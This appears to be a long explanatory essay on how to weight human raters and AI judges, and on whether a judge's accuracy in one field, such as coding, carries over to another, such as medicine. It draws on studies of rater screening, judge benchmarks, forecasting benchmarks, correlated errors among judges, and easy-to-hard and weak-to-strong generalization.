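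Asking raters about their expertise is easier than testing it, but much less useful. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who had declared expertise in English language were right 68.5% of the time, and those who hadn't were right 69.0%. Local students with relevant training were right 80.8% of the time. The paper suggests the crowd workers may not have realized "English language" meant linguistics. A firm that asks its coding raters whether they have "medical experience" could have the same problem, since some might count a first-aid course.

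Partial expertise may also make raters too willing to follow an AI judge. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared deep experts with near-experts, whose knowledge matched the questions less closely. When they reviewed cases where an AI judge had disagreed with them about an answer's relevance, both groups stood by their own verdict 15–17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the judge's verdict significantly more often, while deep experts were more likely to accept it as a reasonable alternative to their own. If the firm shows its coding raters an AI judge's reasoning about a medical answer, they may repeat the judge's opinion, and the firm may mistake this for agreement between two independent sources.

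### How AI developers choose their raters

The largest AI companies have published little about how they choose raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had released about their models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4. Most of the detail comes from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI described how it hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, but gave no further information about hiring for GPT-4 or later models. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said only that it worked with several platforms that manage data workers.

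The early documents describe different policies at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI tested whether candidates agreed with its own researchers, and Coyne reports that 75% agreement was a soft threshold. Anthropic chose workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with its models. It banned a few who did very poor work but didn't filter people by agreement, and it gave all the comparisons it kept equal weight in training.

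Developers in other, more recent projects have screened raters separately for each subject or language. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes about 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 people. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for coding, and fluency for other languages. They could search the web but not use language models.

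Other projects test raters on the work itself. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, put all its raters through a calibration phase and kept only those whose agreement with expert labels reached a threshold. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like AI answers sound in 47 languages, used outside raters who had to pass a fluency test for each language they worked in. It also hired an expert for each of 43 of the languages, whose labels helped show what the other raters missed.

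A screen is a very crude way to weight raters, since everyone who fails gets zero weight and everyone who passes usually counts the same. That may be sensible, given how hard it is to estimate finer weights. These projects also test people in the subject or language they will rate, which avoids most of the problem of relying on records from other domains. The firm could do the same by giving its coders a short medical test.

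But passing a screen doesn't guarantee accuracy even on closely related work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 200 workers first judged three summaries on six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness to the original document. Only 26 made at most one mistake. Those 26 then had to complete about an hour of further rating, and 12 did, at a cost of about $43 per person found.

Zhang and colleagues gave these 12 workers a slightly different task, rating how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight finished it. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for workers who hadn't been screened. So whatever the screen selected for carried over to the new task.

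The screened workers may not have been accurate, however. On a sample of 50 questions, their ratings correlated only 0.03 with expert judgment. The 95% range runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be fairly high or negative. The workers may have shared a reasonable interpretation of the task that differed from the experts'. If the firm had judged its screen by agreement alone, it would have considered it a success.

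### When disagreement isn't an error

Filtering by agreement can also remove people who are neither careless nor mistaken. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings for each pair of answers, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three ratings that agreed most and averaged them. If even those three were far apart, they dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important.

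Suppose five people give ratings of −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. Their average is zero, so as a group they have no preference. The filter keeps only −2, −2 and −1, so the final label marks the first answer as better. This improves the data if the other two raters misread the question, but if they wanted something different from a chatbot, it removes their view and makes the group look more unanimous than it was. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the high agreement they report is partly a result of this filtering.

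A minority can fare even worse under Dawid–Skene weights. Suppose ten raters judge whether 100 blunt replies to frightened patients are acceptable. Seven have one view of bluntness and three have another, and the two groups agree on only 40 of the replies. The procedure takes the majority's view as the truth and gives the three an accuracy of 40%. Each of them gets a weight of ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41, so when one of them calls a reply unacceptable, that counts as evidence that it is acceptable. A rater who clicked at random would get a weight of about zero, which is higher than the weight given to these three sincere raters.

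Coyne considers agreement a fair test of raters who apply the designers' preferences or report facts, but not of raters who represent the public, because the public really does disagree. OpenAI's early screen fit its stated aim, since its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A company that wanted to learn community standards would defeat its purpose by removing everyone who disagreed with its staff. Coyne argues from principle and doesn't measure how many minority views real screening has removed.

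Experts can also reasonably disagree. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 judgments about conversations and mostly, but not always, agreed. The paper concludes that nobody should treat such labels as ground truth. It compares AI models' and crowds' agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other. By that standard, a rater who differs from one expert about as often as the other experts do has done nothing wrong.

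A model can be trained on the whole spread of labels instead of a single label, so that a reply seven people accept and three reject counts as 70% acceptable. Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift*, compared eight ways of doing this on four language and vision tasks, and tested the resulting models on data from new domains. Models trained on the average of the eight kinds of label estimated their own uncertainty better in most settings, and were about as accurate as models trained on majority votes. Averaging helped most when the labels were highly subjective and there was a moderate amount of training data.

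Keeping the spread of raters' answers preserves a minority's view only if the pool includes that minority. More than half of the InstructGPT raters were in Southeast Asia, and three-quarters were under 35. Coyne describes a more deliberate approach called jury learning, in which the developer models each rater individually, then chooses which groups decide a question and in what proportions. That choice is still a value judgment, but someone is responsible for it.

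The firm can't tell error from a difference in values by looking at the labels. Three raters who share a false belief about warfarin can produce the same labels as three who share a dislike of bluntness. Somebody has to decide whether a question is about facts or values before scoring anyone. Many medical answers raise both kinds of question, because the dose may be wrong and the tone may be harsh, and a single preference between two answers mixes them. Coyne recommends splitting such work into parts, so the firm could ask about the dose and the tone separately and use accuracy weights only for the dose.

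## Does an AI judge that is accurate in one field stay accurate in another?

The firm's AI judges can answer thousands of coding gold questions in an afternoon, so luck has little effect on their coding scores. The firm still has to discount those scores when using the judges for medicine, because it has few medical questions whose answers physicians agree on. General-purpose judges are common in medicine. Of the 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 43 used AI judges with no medical specialization.

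### How to score an AI judge

Researchers score a judge on answers whose quality they already know. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of answers to hard questions, and the judge has to pick the correct answer in each pair. GPT-4o wrote 350 of the pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 270 (*Diffusion Reward Models*, 2026). RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases in six groups, including factuality, mathematics and safety. Most of the cases offer one good answer and three bad ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026), so a judge that guesses gets 25% on these, compared with 50% on JudgeBench.

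Guessing raises a weak judge's score. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives a JudgeBench score of about 64% for GPT-4o and the best early reward models. If a judge either knows which of two answers is right or picks one at random, that score would mean it knew the right answer about 28% of the time.

A judge can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out with pairs of conversations about the same document. In one conversation of each pair, the chatbot makes a single mistake of one of seven kinds, such as inventing an answer the document doesn't contain or contradicting something it said earlier. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the bad reply and names the kind of mistake.

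Tang and colleagues then put judges and pairs on a single Elo scale, like the one for chess players. The chance that a judge gets a pair right is

1 / (1 + 10^−((judge's rating − pair's rating) / 400)).

For example, a typical pair in which the chatbot should have asked what the user meant is rated 1525. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is rated 1959 and has a 92% chance of judging it correctly. Claude Opus 4.7, rated 1510, has a 48% chance, and the weakest judge, gpt-oss-20b, has a 1% chance.

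### From one subject to another

Tang and colleagues rated 21 judges separately on conversations about machine learning papers, biomedical research and companies' annual reports. They concluded that judging skill is "largely domain-invariant". Their published ratings give these rank correlations.

| Subjects | All 21 judges | Ten best judges overall |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and biomedicine | 0.97 | 0.77 |
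| Machine learning and finance | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Biomedicine and finance | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The correlations in the middle column are far higher than any reported for human forecasters or raters, partly because they include some very weak judges that do badly on everything, like the firm's random clickers. Among the judges ranked third to tenth, the correlation between machine learning and finance is only about 0.2. Luck probably explains much of that drop, since the 95% range for one of these judges in a single subject is typically 80 or 90 points either way, wider than most of the gaps between them.

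For some purposes, the order of the middle-ranked judges doesn't matter. A firm usually wants one or two good AI judges, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all three subjects, so a firm that had tested judges on any one subject would have chosen the best judge for the other two.

However, the judge does the same task in every subject. It looks for the same seven mistakes, and a document supplies the facts, so careful reading probably matters more than medical knowledge. We should expect lower correlations when there is no document to check, as may be the case when a user asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together.

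A judge's record also depends on which model wrote the test. GPT-5.5 wrote these conversations and ranked second among the judges. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 judges barely changed. If a model wrote the firm's coding questions, the firm should not use them to compare that model with others.

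### When the task changes too

Accuracy carries over less well when the judge does a different kind of work. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models on deciding whether another model's answer matched the correct one, which the judges could see. The best judges were right 92–97% of the time on mathematics but 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Across all the judges, the drop from mathematics to general questions ranged from under 10% to nearly 40%, so the firm would learn little about any particular judge from an average drop.

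The order changed as well. Phi-4 was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones, at 89.6%, but came ninth when the judges had to score the quality of conversations. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, came first on conversations. (The standard for the conversations was the scores of two much larger models, so this partly measures agreement with them.)

The best setting for a judge can also differ between fields. On a test of what pronouns refer to, Qwen3-4B was right 71% of the time when limited to ten tokens (a few words) and 95% of the time when it could reason first. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges that Laddha and colleagues tried both ways did better with quick verdicts. So if the firm chooses the cheapest setting that works on coding, that setting may be wrong for medicine.

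*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) uses larger models to judge whether answers are accurate, and shows how much two parts of one benchmark can differ.

| Judge, default settings | Easier part | Harder part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.7% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.8% | 57.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.8% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95.7% | 34.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.4% | 70.2% |
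| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94.1% | 66.0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.26, but with only six judges, the true correlation could be almost anything. The scores in the easier column are also too close together to rank the judges well. gpt-oss-120b was the best judge on the harder part but came 20th out of 21 in RankJudge.

Different judges can also be best at different parts of the same job. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) had eight models check whether each cited source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. No model was best at both.

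### Different knowledge or different priorities

Sometimes a judge does badly in a new domain because it rewards the wrong qualities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 datasets of paired answers. The wordier answer tended to be preferred in one of them, Nectar, and rejected in another, PPE Best-of-K. A judge that favours long answers would therefore look better on Nectar than on PPE Best-of-K, even if it could assess the content of both equally well.

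Cao and colleagues asked 21 judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, detail and correctness. Even when two judges disagreed about which answer was better, they usually agreed about which was clearer or more detailed. Across all the qualities, they agreed 86% of the time, excluding two judges whose verdicts depended heavily on which answer came first. The judges differed more in how much weight they gave each quality. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

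This kind of problem can be fixed with fairly few labelled examples. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on the 87 qualities, but used labelled examples from the new dataset to work out how much each quality should count. Average accuracy across the 17 datasets rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved. In a comparison of four judges, 256 labels per dataset were enough for gains of 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points.

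But the judges agreed much less about facts. When they disagreed overall, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Changing the weights can make a correct dose count for more in a judge's verdict, but it can't make the judge better at identifying the correct dose.

### A general factor in AI models

AI models seem to have a general factor of capability, whether or not people have a general factor of correctness. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% on twelve benchmarks, where the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Ruan and colleagues had already used a few such factors in 2024 to predict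 how models would do on other tasks, including agent tasks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and an α of 2, the formula predicts 30% for GPT-4o and 71% for GPT-5. With one number per model, it explained 81% of the variation in scores, on average, on benchmarks that had more than 40 of them.

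This looks like good news for the firm, because a model's coding score should say a lot about its general capability. But these studies mix old models with new ones and small models with large ones. Zhu found that release date alone explained about half of the variation in the general factor. If it also explained half of the variation in each of two benchmarks that correlate at 0.79, the correlation among models released at the same time would be

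(0.79 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.58.

The size of the discount depends on which correlation applies. With the earlier figures for human raters, an unlimited coding record is as informative as about 55 medical gold questions at a correlation of 0.79, but only about 17 at 0.58. A firm choosing between this month's best models is closer to the second case, since it has already ruled out models from 2023.

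Some models also specialize in ways the general factor doesn't capture. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Zhu found that, with the best-fitting methods, several factors predicted a model's score on a new benchmark better than one factor did. However, the improvement equaled only about 4% of the variation in scores, and it disappeared with another type of method.

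*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the comparison closest to the firm's problem. One factor explained 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. Yet the correlation between HumanEval, which tests coding, and MMLU-Pro, which tests hard questions from many subjects, was only 0.04. This shows that a large general factor can coexist with a very low correlation between two particular tests, which is the kind of comparison the firm cares about. The 0.04 figure may rest on as few as five models, so it doesn't show that coding and knowledge are unrelated.

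### Does solving a problem predict judging answers to it?

The model that is best at answering medical questions may not be the best judge of medical answers. Being able to solve a problem helps a judge, because it can compare its own solution with the answers it is judging. But it may also check those answers poorly or be overconfident in its own solution.

There is some evidence that the model that classifies best is not always the best judge. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) tested models on both tasks, using work from customer service centres. The best classifier, Qwen-3.8-27B, had an agreement of 0.52 with the reference verdicts when it acted as a judge, compared with 0.60 for the best judge, Gemini-3.8-Flash. Among "decision models", which return a decision directly instead of writing an answer, the best classifier, Gemini-Decision-1,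 reached 0.42 as a judge, compared with 0.52 for the best judge.

Model size also mattered more for judging than for classification. Decision models with 9 billion parameters had less than half the agreement with the reference verdicts that versions three times as large had. A small model that does well on the firm's classification work might therefore be a poor judge. The reference verdicts came from other AI models, though, so a judge could lose points for being right when the reference was wrong.

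Tang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from Opus 4.7, a strong model that ranked below the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. They think it reached its verdicts too quickly, and four rewritten prompts failed to bring it up to Sonnet's level. But Opus rose to third place when it wrote the conversations itself, so its poor result partly reflects which model wrote them.

None of this compares how well a model answers questions with how well it judges answers to the same questions. The firm could easily do that by having each model answer a set of medical questions, then judge other models' answers to them. If a model mostly misjudged answers to the questions it had got wrong, the firm could use widely available medical exam scores to help choose a judge.

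### Forecasting as a test

Many benchmark questions have been online for years, so a model may have seen the answers during training. Forecasting questions avoid this problem if the events happen after training ends. They also have a clear standard of accuracy, because the answer doesn't depend on the opinion of a physician or another model.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight models 287 yes-or-no questions in nine domains. Their benchmark, FABench, asks for forecasts as of July 1, 2026, and lets the models search only for material published before that date. The score is the Brier Index,

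100 × (1 − √Brier score),

which gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always answering 0.5. With search, the average across the eight models was 63.2 on health but 49.1 on culture and 49.8 on weather. Those figures correspond to Brier scores of about 0.14, 0.26 and 0.25. So the same models were useful on health and slightly worse than a constant 0.5 on culture.

These are averages over models, so they show that accuracy changed, but not whether the models' ranking did. Some domains are also small, with only 16 questions on culture and 13 on weather. Using eight models doesn't make up for this, because they all answered the same few questions.

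The table shows how much search raised or lowered FABench scores in each domain, on average, compared with forecasts made without it.

| Domain | Questions | News archive only | Archive and web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 27 | +3.5 | +6.3 |
| Culture | 16 | +1.7 | +5.4 |
| Weather | 13 | +1.3 | +4.3 |
| Finance | 77 | +4.5 | +4.3 |
| Health | 24 | +2.3 | +4.0 |
| Economy | 65 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
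| Politics | 33 | +0.4 | +2.1 |
| Sports | 17 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| Geopolitics | 15 | −2.3 | −0.7 |

Search improved every model overall but made every model worse in at least one domain. Kimi K3 gained 5.8 points overall and lost 4.8 on geopolitics. Wang and colleagues suggest that news about geopolitics consists largely of commentary and competing predictions, which may mislead a model more than it helps. A firm that saw a search tool improve its coding judge would be taking a risk by giving its medical judge the same tool if the web is full of bad advice about the drug being assessed.

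Wang and colleagues think that a model's place in the ranking depends more on its research than on its prior knowledge. How much a model gained from searching correlated weakly with its accuracy without search (a rank correlation of 0.24) and strongly with the number of pages it read (0.83). But the models' ranks with and without search correlated at 0.79, and most models moved by only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from first to fourth because it read less than one page per question.

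Accurate judges were also not always well calibrated. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were within a point of each other on the Brier Index, but the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 11 percentage points for Opus and 6 for Astra. If the firm weights judges by their stated confidence, it needs to check calibration separately.

### The dispute over ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. It also named an AI system, Cassi, that ranked above them on one kind of question, those taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the benchmark showed models the current market price. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, so it may have done little more than copy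 them.

In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) used the benchmark's public data to calculate how much the price was worth. The table shows Brier Index scores, adjusted for question difficulty, as of August 2026.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
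| The same test models, without the price | 51.5 |

ForecastBench's test models would have done better by repeating the market price than by trying to improve on it. Without the price, they did barely better than always answering 0.5. Anyone who took their score of 68.1 as a sign of general forecasting skill would have greatly overestimated how well they would do on a question with no market.

This doesn't show that Cassi or the other leading systems were copying. Cassi scored well above the copying line, and so did the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. One superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right." After adjusting for the number of forecasters in the data (527), Dominus found none that had demonstrably beaten the price and 442 that had done worse.

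The human data in the comparison are also limited. The superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had been resolved by August 2026. Cassi answered different questions. The institute found no statistically significant difference between Cassi and the superforecasters (p = 0.41) and said the results fit parity better than a clear AI lead. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

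FABench provides some evidence that leading AI forecasters don't need to see a market's price, because they can find much of the information it contains by searching. The benchmark blocked prediction-market sites. With search, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it on 54 questions that also had a market. Without search, all eight did worse than the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. Some of these markets may have been easy to match, since half of the contracts in the benchmark had less than about $10,400 in trades.

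An AI judge's coding record can likewise depend on information the judge was given. A judge that sees the results of automated tests may only be repeating them, and the judges in SLMJury could see the correct answer. Before using such a record for medicine, the firm should hide the test results and score the judge on coding again. If its accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, 60% is the better starting point for estimating its accuracy in medicine.

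### Weighting weak judges with few labels

If no single judge is reliable on medicine, the firm can combine several. In 2025, Saad-Falcon and colleagues proposed Weaver, a system for weighting weak verifiers (judges that are often wrong about whether an answer is correct) when few labels are available. The general approach is to estimate each judge's accuracy mostly from how often the judges agree, as the Dawid–Skene method does for human raters. With three judges, we can do the calculation by hand.

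Suppose judges A, B and C each decide whether thousands of medical answers are correct. They err independently, and each is as likely to pass a wrong answer as to fail a right one. If two judges have accuracies p and q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

1. Measure the agreement. A and B agree on 66% of the answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%.
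2. Put these rates into the left side of the formula, which gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08.
3. Multiply the two numbers that involve A and divide by the third. This gives 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, which is (2p − 1)² for judge A. The square root is 0.8, so A's accuracy is 90%.
4. Do the same for the others. B's accuracy is 70% and C's is 60%.
5. Turn the accuracies into log-odds weights, which are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. A outvotes B and C together, so the panel is right 90% of the time. A simple majority would be right 83% of the time.

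No one has labelled any answers yet. But, as with human raters, accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40% would produce exactly the same agreement rates, so the firm needs a few labels to find out which set is right. Twenty would almost certainly be enough, because a judge with 90% accuracy would get about 18 right and one with 10% about two. Measuring A's accuracy to within five percentage points from labels alone would take about 140 labels.

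The method needs a lot of unlabelled answers instead. With 1,000 answers, luck would typically move the 54% agreement rate by 1.6 points. A rise to 55.6% would lower the estimate for A from 90% to 84%. With 10,000 answers, a typical error would change the estimate by only about two points. Human raters would be far too expensive, but AI judges can grade that many answers cheaply.

The assumption of independent errors is harder to satisfy. Suppose B and C are versions of the same model and share some mistakes, so they agree on 70% of the answers instead of 54%. The true accuracies are still 90% for A, 70% for B and 60% for C, but the same calculation now estimates them at 68%, 95% and 72%. B gets enough weight to decide every question, so the panel's accuracy falls to 70%, compared with 77% for a simple majority vote.

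The firm could usually catch this mistake by testing A and B on fifty labelled answers, because A would get about 45 right and B about 35. It could also group related models and count each group as one judge, as Shapley and Grofman suggested for people.

### When different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can share mistakes too, perhaps because they learned from much of the same text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged the 92 HealthBench items that a decision model called Jev had got wrong, with physicians' verdicts as the standard. They repeated Jev's wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's.

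Some of these shared errors may be the physicians' own, since physicians often disagree on HealthBench. If a physician's verdict is wrong, every judge that gets the item right will seem to make the same mistake. However, the paper found shared errors on other tests as well. When another decision model, Decider, was confident and wrong, the median verdict of the three language models was the same wrong answer in 73 of 84 cases.

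Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose each is wrong 27.5% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and both rate a combination of drugs as safe. If they err independently, the chance that they are right is 87%. If each repeats 55.8% of the other's errors, the chance falls to 80%, compared with 72.5% for one judge alone. The correlation between their errors is then 0.39, and by the formula for linked questions, ten such judges provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

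Panels of AI judges have therefore been less useful than their individual records suggest. In the main comparison in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median of the three language models did not beat the most accurate single judge on any test, and on essay grading it was 12.8 points worse. The best judge was chosen on the same items, which gives it an advantage. Laddha and colleagues found that combining three of their best small judges added only 0.06 percentage points. When they let judges debate each other, accuracy fell in every setup they tried.

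Eight models can be as wrong as one when they all rely on the same bad source. One FABench question was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. The models gave this a probability of 72% to 99% because published forecasts were well above that figure, and they treated the few pessimistic forecasts as unlikely extremes. The film earned $43.1 million. On 28 of the 287 questions, none of the eight models did better than a forecast of 50%, with or without search.

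A fourth AI judge with an excellent coding record may therefore be less useful to the firm than a pharmacist with an ordinary record. In the example with two judges, a pharmacist who is also wrong 27.5% of the time, but makes different mistakes, would raise the chance of a correct joint verdict to 87% instead of 80%. The firm can check whether its pharmacists make different mistakes by giving them the medical questions its AI judges got wrong, mixed with some the judges got right.

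## Can a record earned on checkable tasks be trusted where answers cannot be checked?

The firm has little use for weights when physicians can settle a medical question quickly, because it can pay them for the right answer. It needs weights for questions that nobody can settle at a reasonable price. Some take too long to check, such as whether every step of a 40-page treatment plan is sound. Others won't have an answer for years, such as whether a new drug damages the heart after a decade of use. Specialists disagree on still others.

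The firm also can't test its weights on these questions. To estimate the correlation in the discount formula, it has to score the same sources in both domains, and here it has scores in only one. Medical gold questions are of limited help because they are the ones physicians agree on. A judge could do well on them by recalling textbook facts and still be useless for judging the treatment plan.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways to train an AI agent on tasks that people can't reliably supervise. Developers can train it on related tasks that are easier to supervise and trust that the skill carries over, or try to split the hard task into parts that people can check. The paper casts doubt on the first approach. Models have become good at writing, which no program can check, but the paper attributes this mostly to direct feedback on similar tasks. People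 can judge writing fairly reliably, so progress in writing is little evidence that skills will carry over to work people can't judge.

### Forecasts for decades ahead

Forecasters earn their records on questions that resolve within months, and people then use those records to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to believe. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that each proper test of this practice would take ten years or more.

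Tetlock's study of experts offers some evidence over shorter periods. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that experts' performance on short-term questions correlated with their performance on long-term ones at 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. Both are higher than the correlations between accuracy inside and outside an expert's specialty (0.39 and 0.31), so accuracy may carry over better to longer-term questions than to new subjects. But most of the questions in Tetlock's study resolved within about five years.

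In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. To give forecasters a fair chance, they chose two things that change slowly: national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no short-term advantage. So if knowledge of a topic helps with near-term questions, that is some reason to trust it on longer-term ones.

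The study was small and rushed, and it measured expertise crudely. A few events could also have changed the result. If Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the specialists' lead would have been larger, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

A forecaster can also be right about next year and wrong about the century because of an error in arithmetic. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% every year, and the years are independent, the risk over 100 years is

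1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Some people would average the yearly risks instead and answer 1%. They would have the same record on one-year questions as someone who answered 63%, because both would put the risk for any single year at 1%.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks. Weighting participants by that accuracy would therefore probably have changed the group's long-term estimates very little, whether or not their skill carried over to long-term forecasts.

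### From easy questions to hard ones

AI researchers can test this without waiting decades. They can train a model only on easy questions, as if nobody knew the answers to the hard ones, and then score it on the hard ones.

Early results looked promising. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used school science, college-level science and mathematics, trivia, and mathematical word problems. They measured accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard questions, and with no training, and calculated

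(easy − none) / (hard − none).

For example, if a model gets 50% with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, then training on easy questions gives 80% of the improvement that training on hard ones does. Hase and colleagues usually found between 70% and 100%. They suspect that easy examples work because they bring out knowledge the model already has.

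Easy questions are also more likely to be labeled correctly. Hase and colleagues note that people who have doctorates, or are studying for them, can get as many as 40% of some specialized physics questions wrong. The firm might therefore train a better medical judge on settled questions than on difficult ones with unreliable answers.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reported much less encouraging results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of thousands of models, and divided each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty. They then trained seven fairly small models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The models improved mainly on questions of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest group did well on the next-easiest groups but much worse on those of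 middle difficulty and above. When the gap in difficulty was large, training sometimes made a model perform worse than it had before.

The two teams may disagree partly because they measured success differently. If training on hard questions adds three percentage points and training on easy ones adds 2.4, Hase and colleagues would report that easy questions gave 80% of the gain from hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of 2.4 points.

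The teams also defined difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues relied mostly on human measures, such as school grade. Kordi and colleagues found that such measures had little relation to how hard questions are for models. The highest correlation was 0.56, for the length of answers to mathematics problems, and several were negative. So the firm can't assume that a question its physicians find easy is also easy for an AI judge.

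*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) sorted problems into five difficulty levels and also found that models trained on easier problems did not generalize to harder ones. Its models trained on the hardest problems could still solve the easy ones, but those that Kordi and colleagues trained often could not.

These studies all measure how well a model does on hard questions after a certain kind of training, but to set weights, the firm needs to know whether the judges that are best on easy questions are also best on hard ones. The formula Kordi and colleagues used to estimate difficulty assumes that they are. Ho and colleagues used the same formula for benchmarks, but Kordi and colleagues set α to 1, so the chance of a right answer depends only on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty.

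Suppose two judges have abilities of 2 and 1. On a question with a difficulty of −1, they have a 95% and an 88% chance of being right. On one with a difficulty of 3, their chances are 27% and 12%. The first judge is still more accurate, but its accuracy on easy questions is much higher than its accuracy on hard ones. The ranking could also change, because the formula preserves it only by assuming that each judge has a single ability across all questions. Kordi and colleagues often found that training a model on hard questions improved its performance on them but didn't help, or even hurt, its performance on easy ones.

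### From weak supervisors to strong models

The firm's raters may also be less capable than the model they are helping to train. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, simulated this at OpenAI by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically ended up about halfway between the weaker model's accuracy and the accuracy it reached with correct labels. If those were 60% and 90%, it would get about 75%. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions recovered nearly 80% of the gap, which would bring it to nearly 84%.

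Much like Hase and colleagues, Burns and colleagues explain their result by saying that the strong model already knows how to do the task, so the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. But the results were particularly poor on ChatGPT's reward-modelling data, the data closest to the firm's work. GPT-4 had also learned from a lot of human writing, so its knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out. A future model that knows things no person has written down might be harder to train this way.

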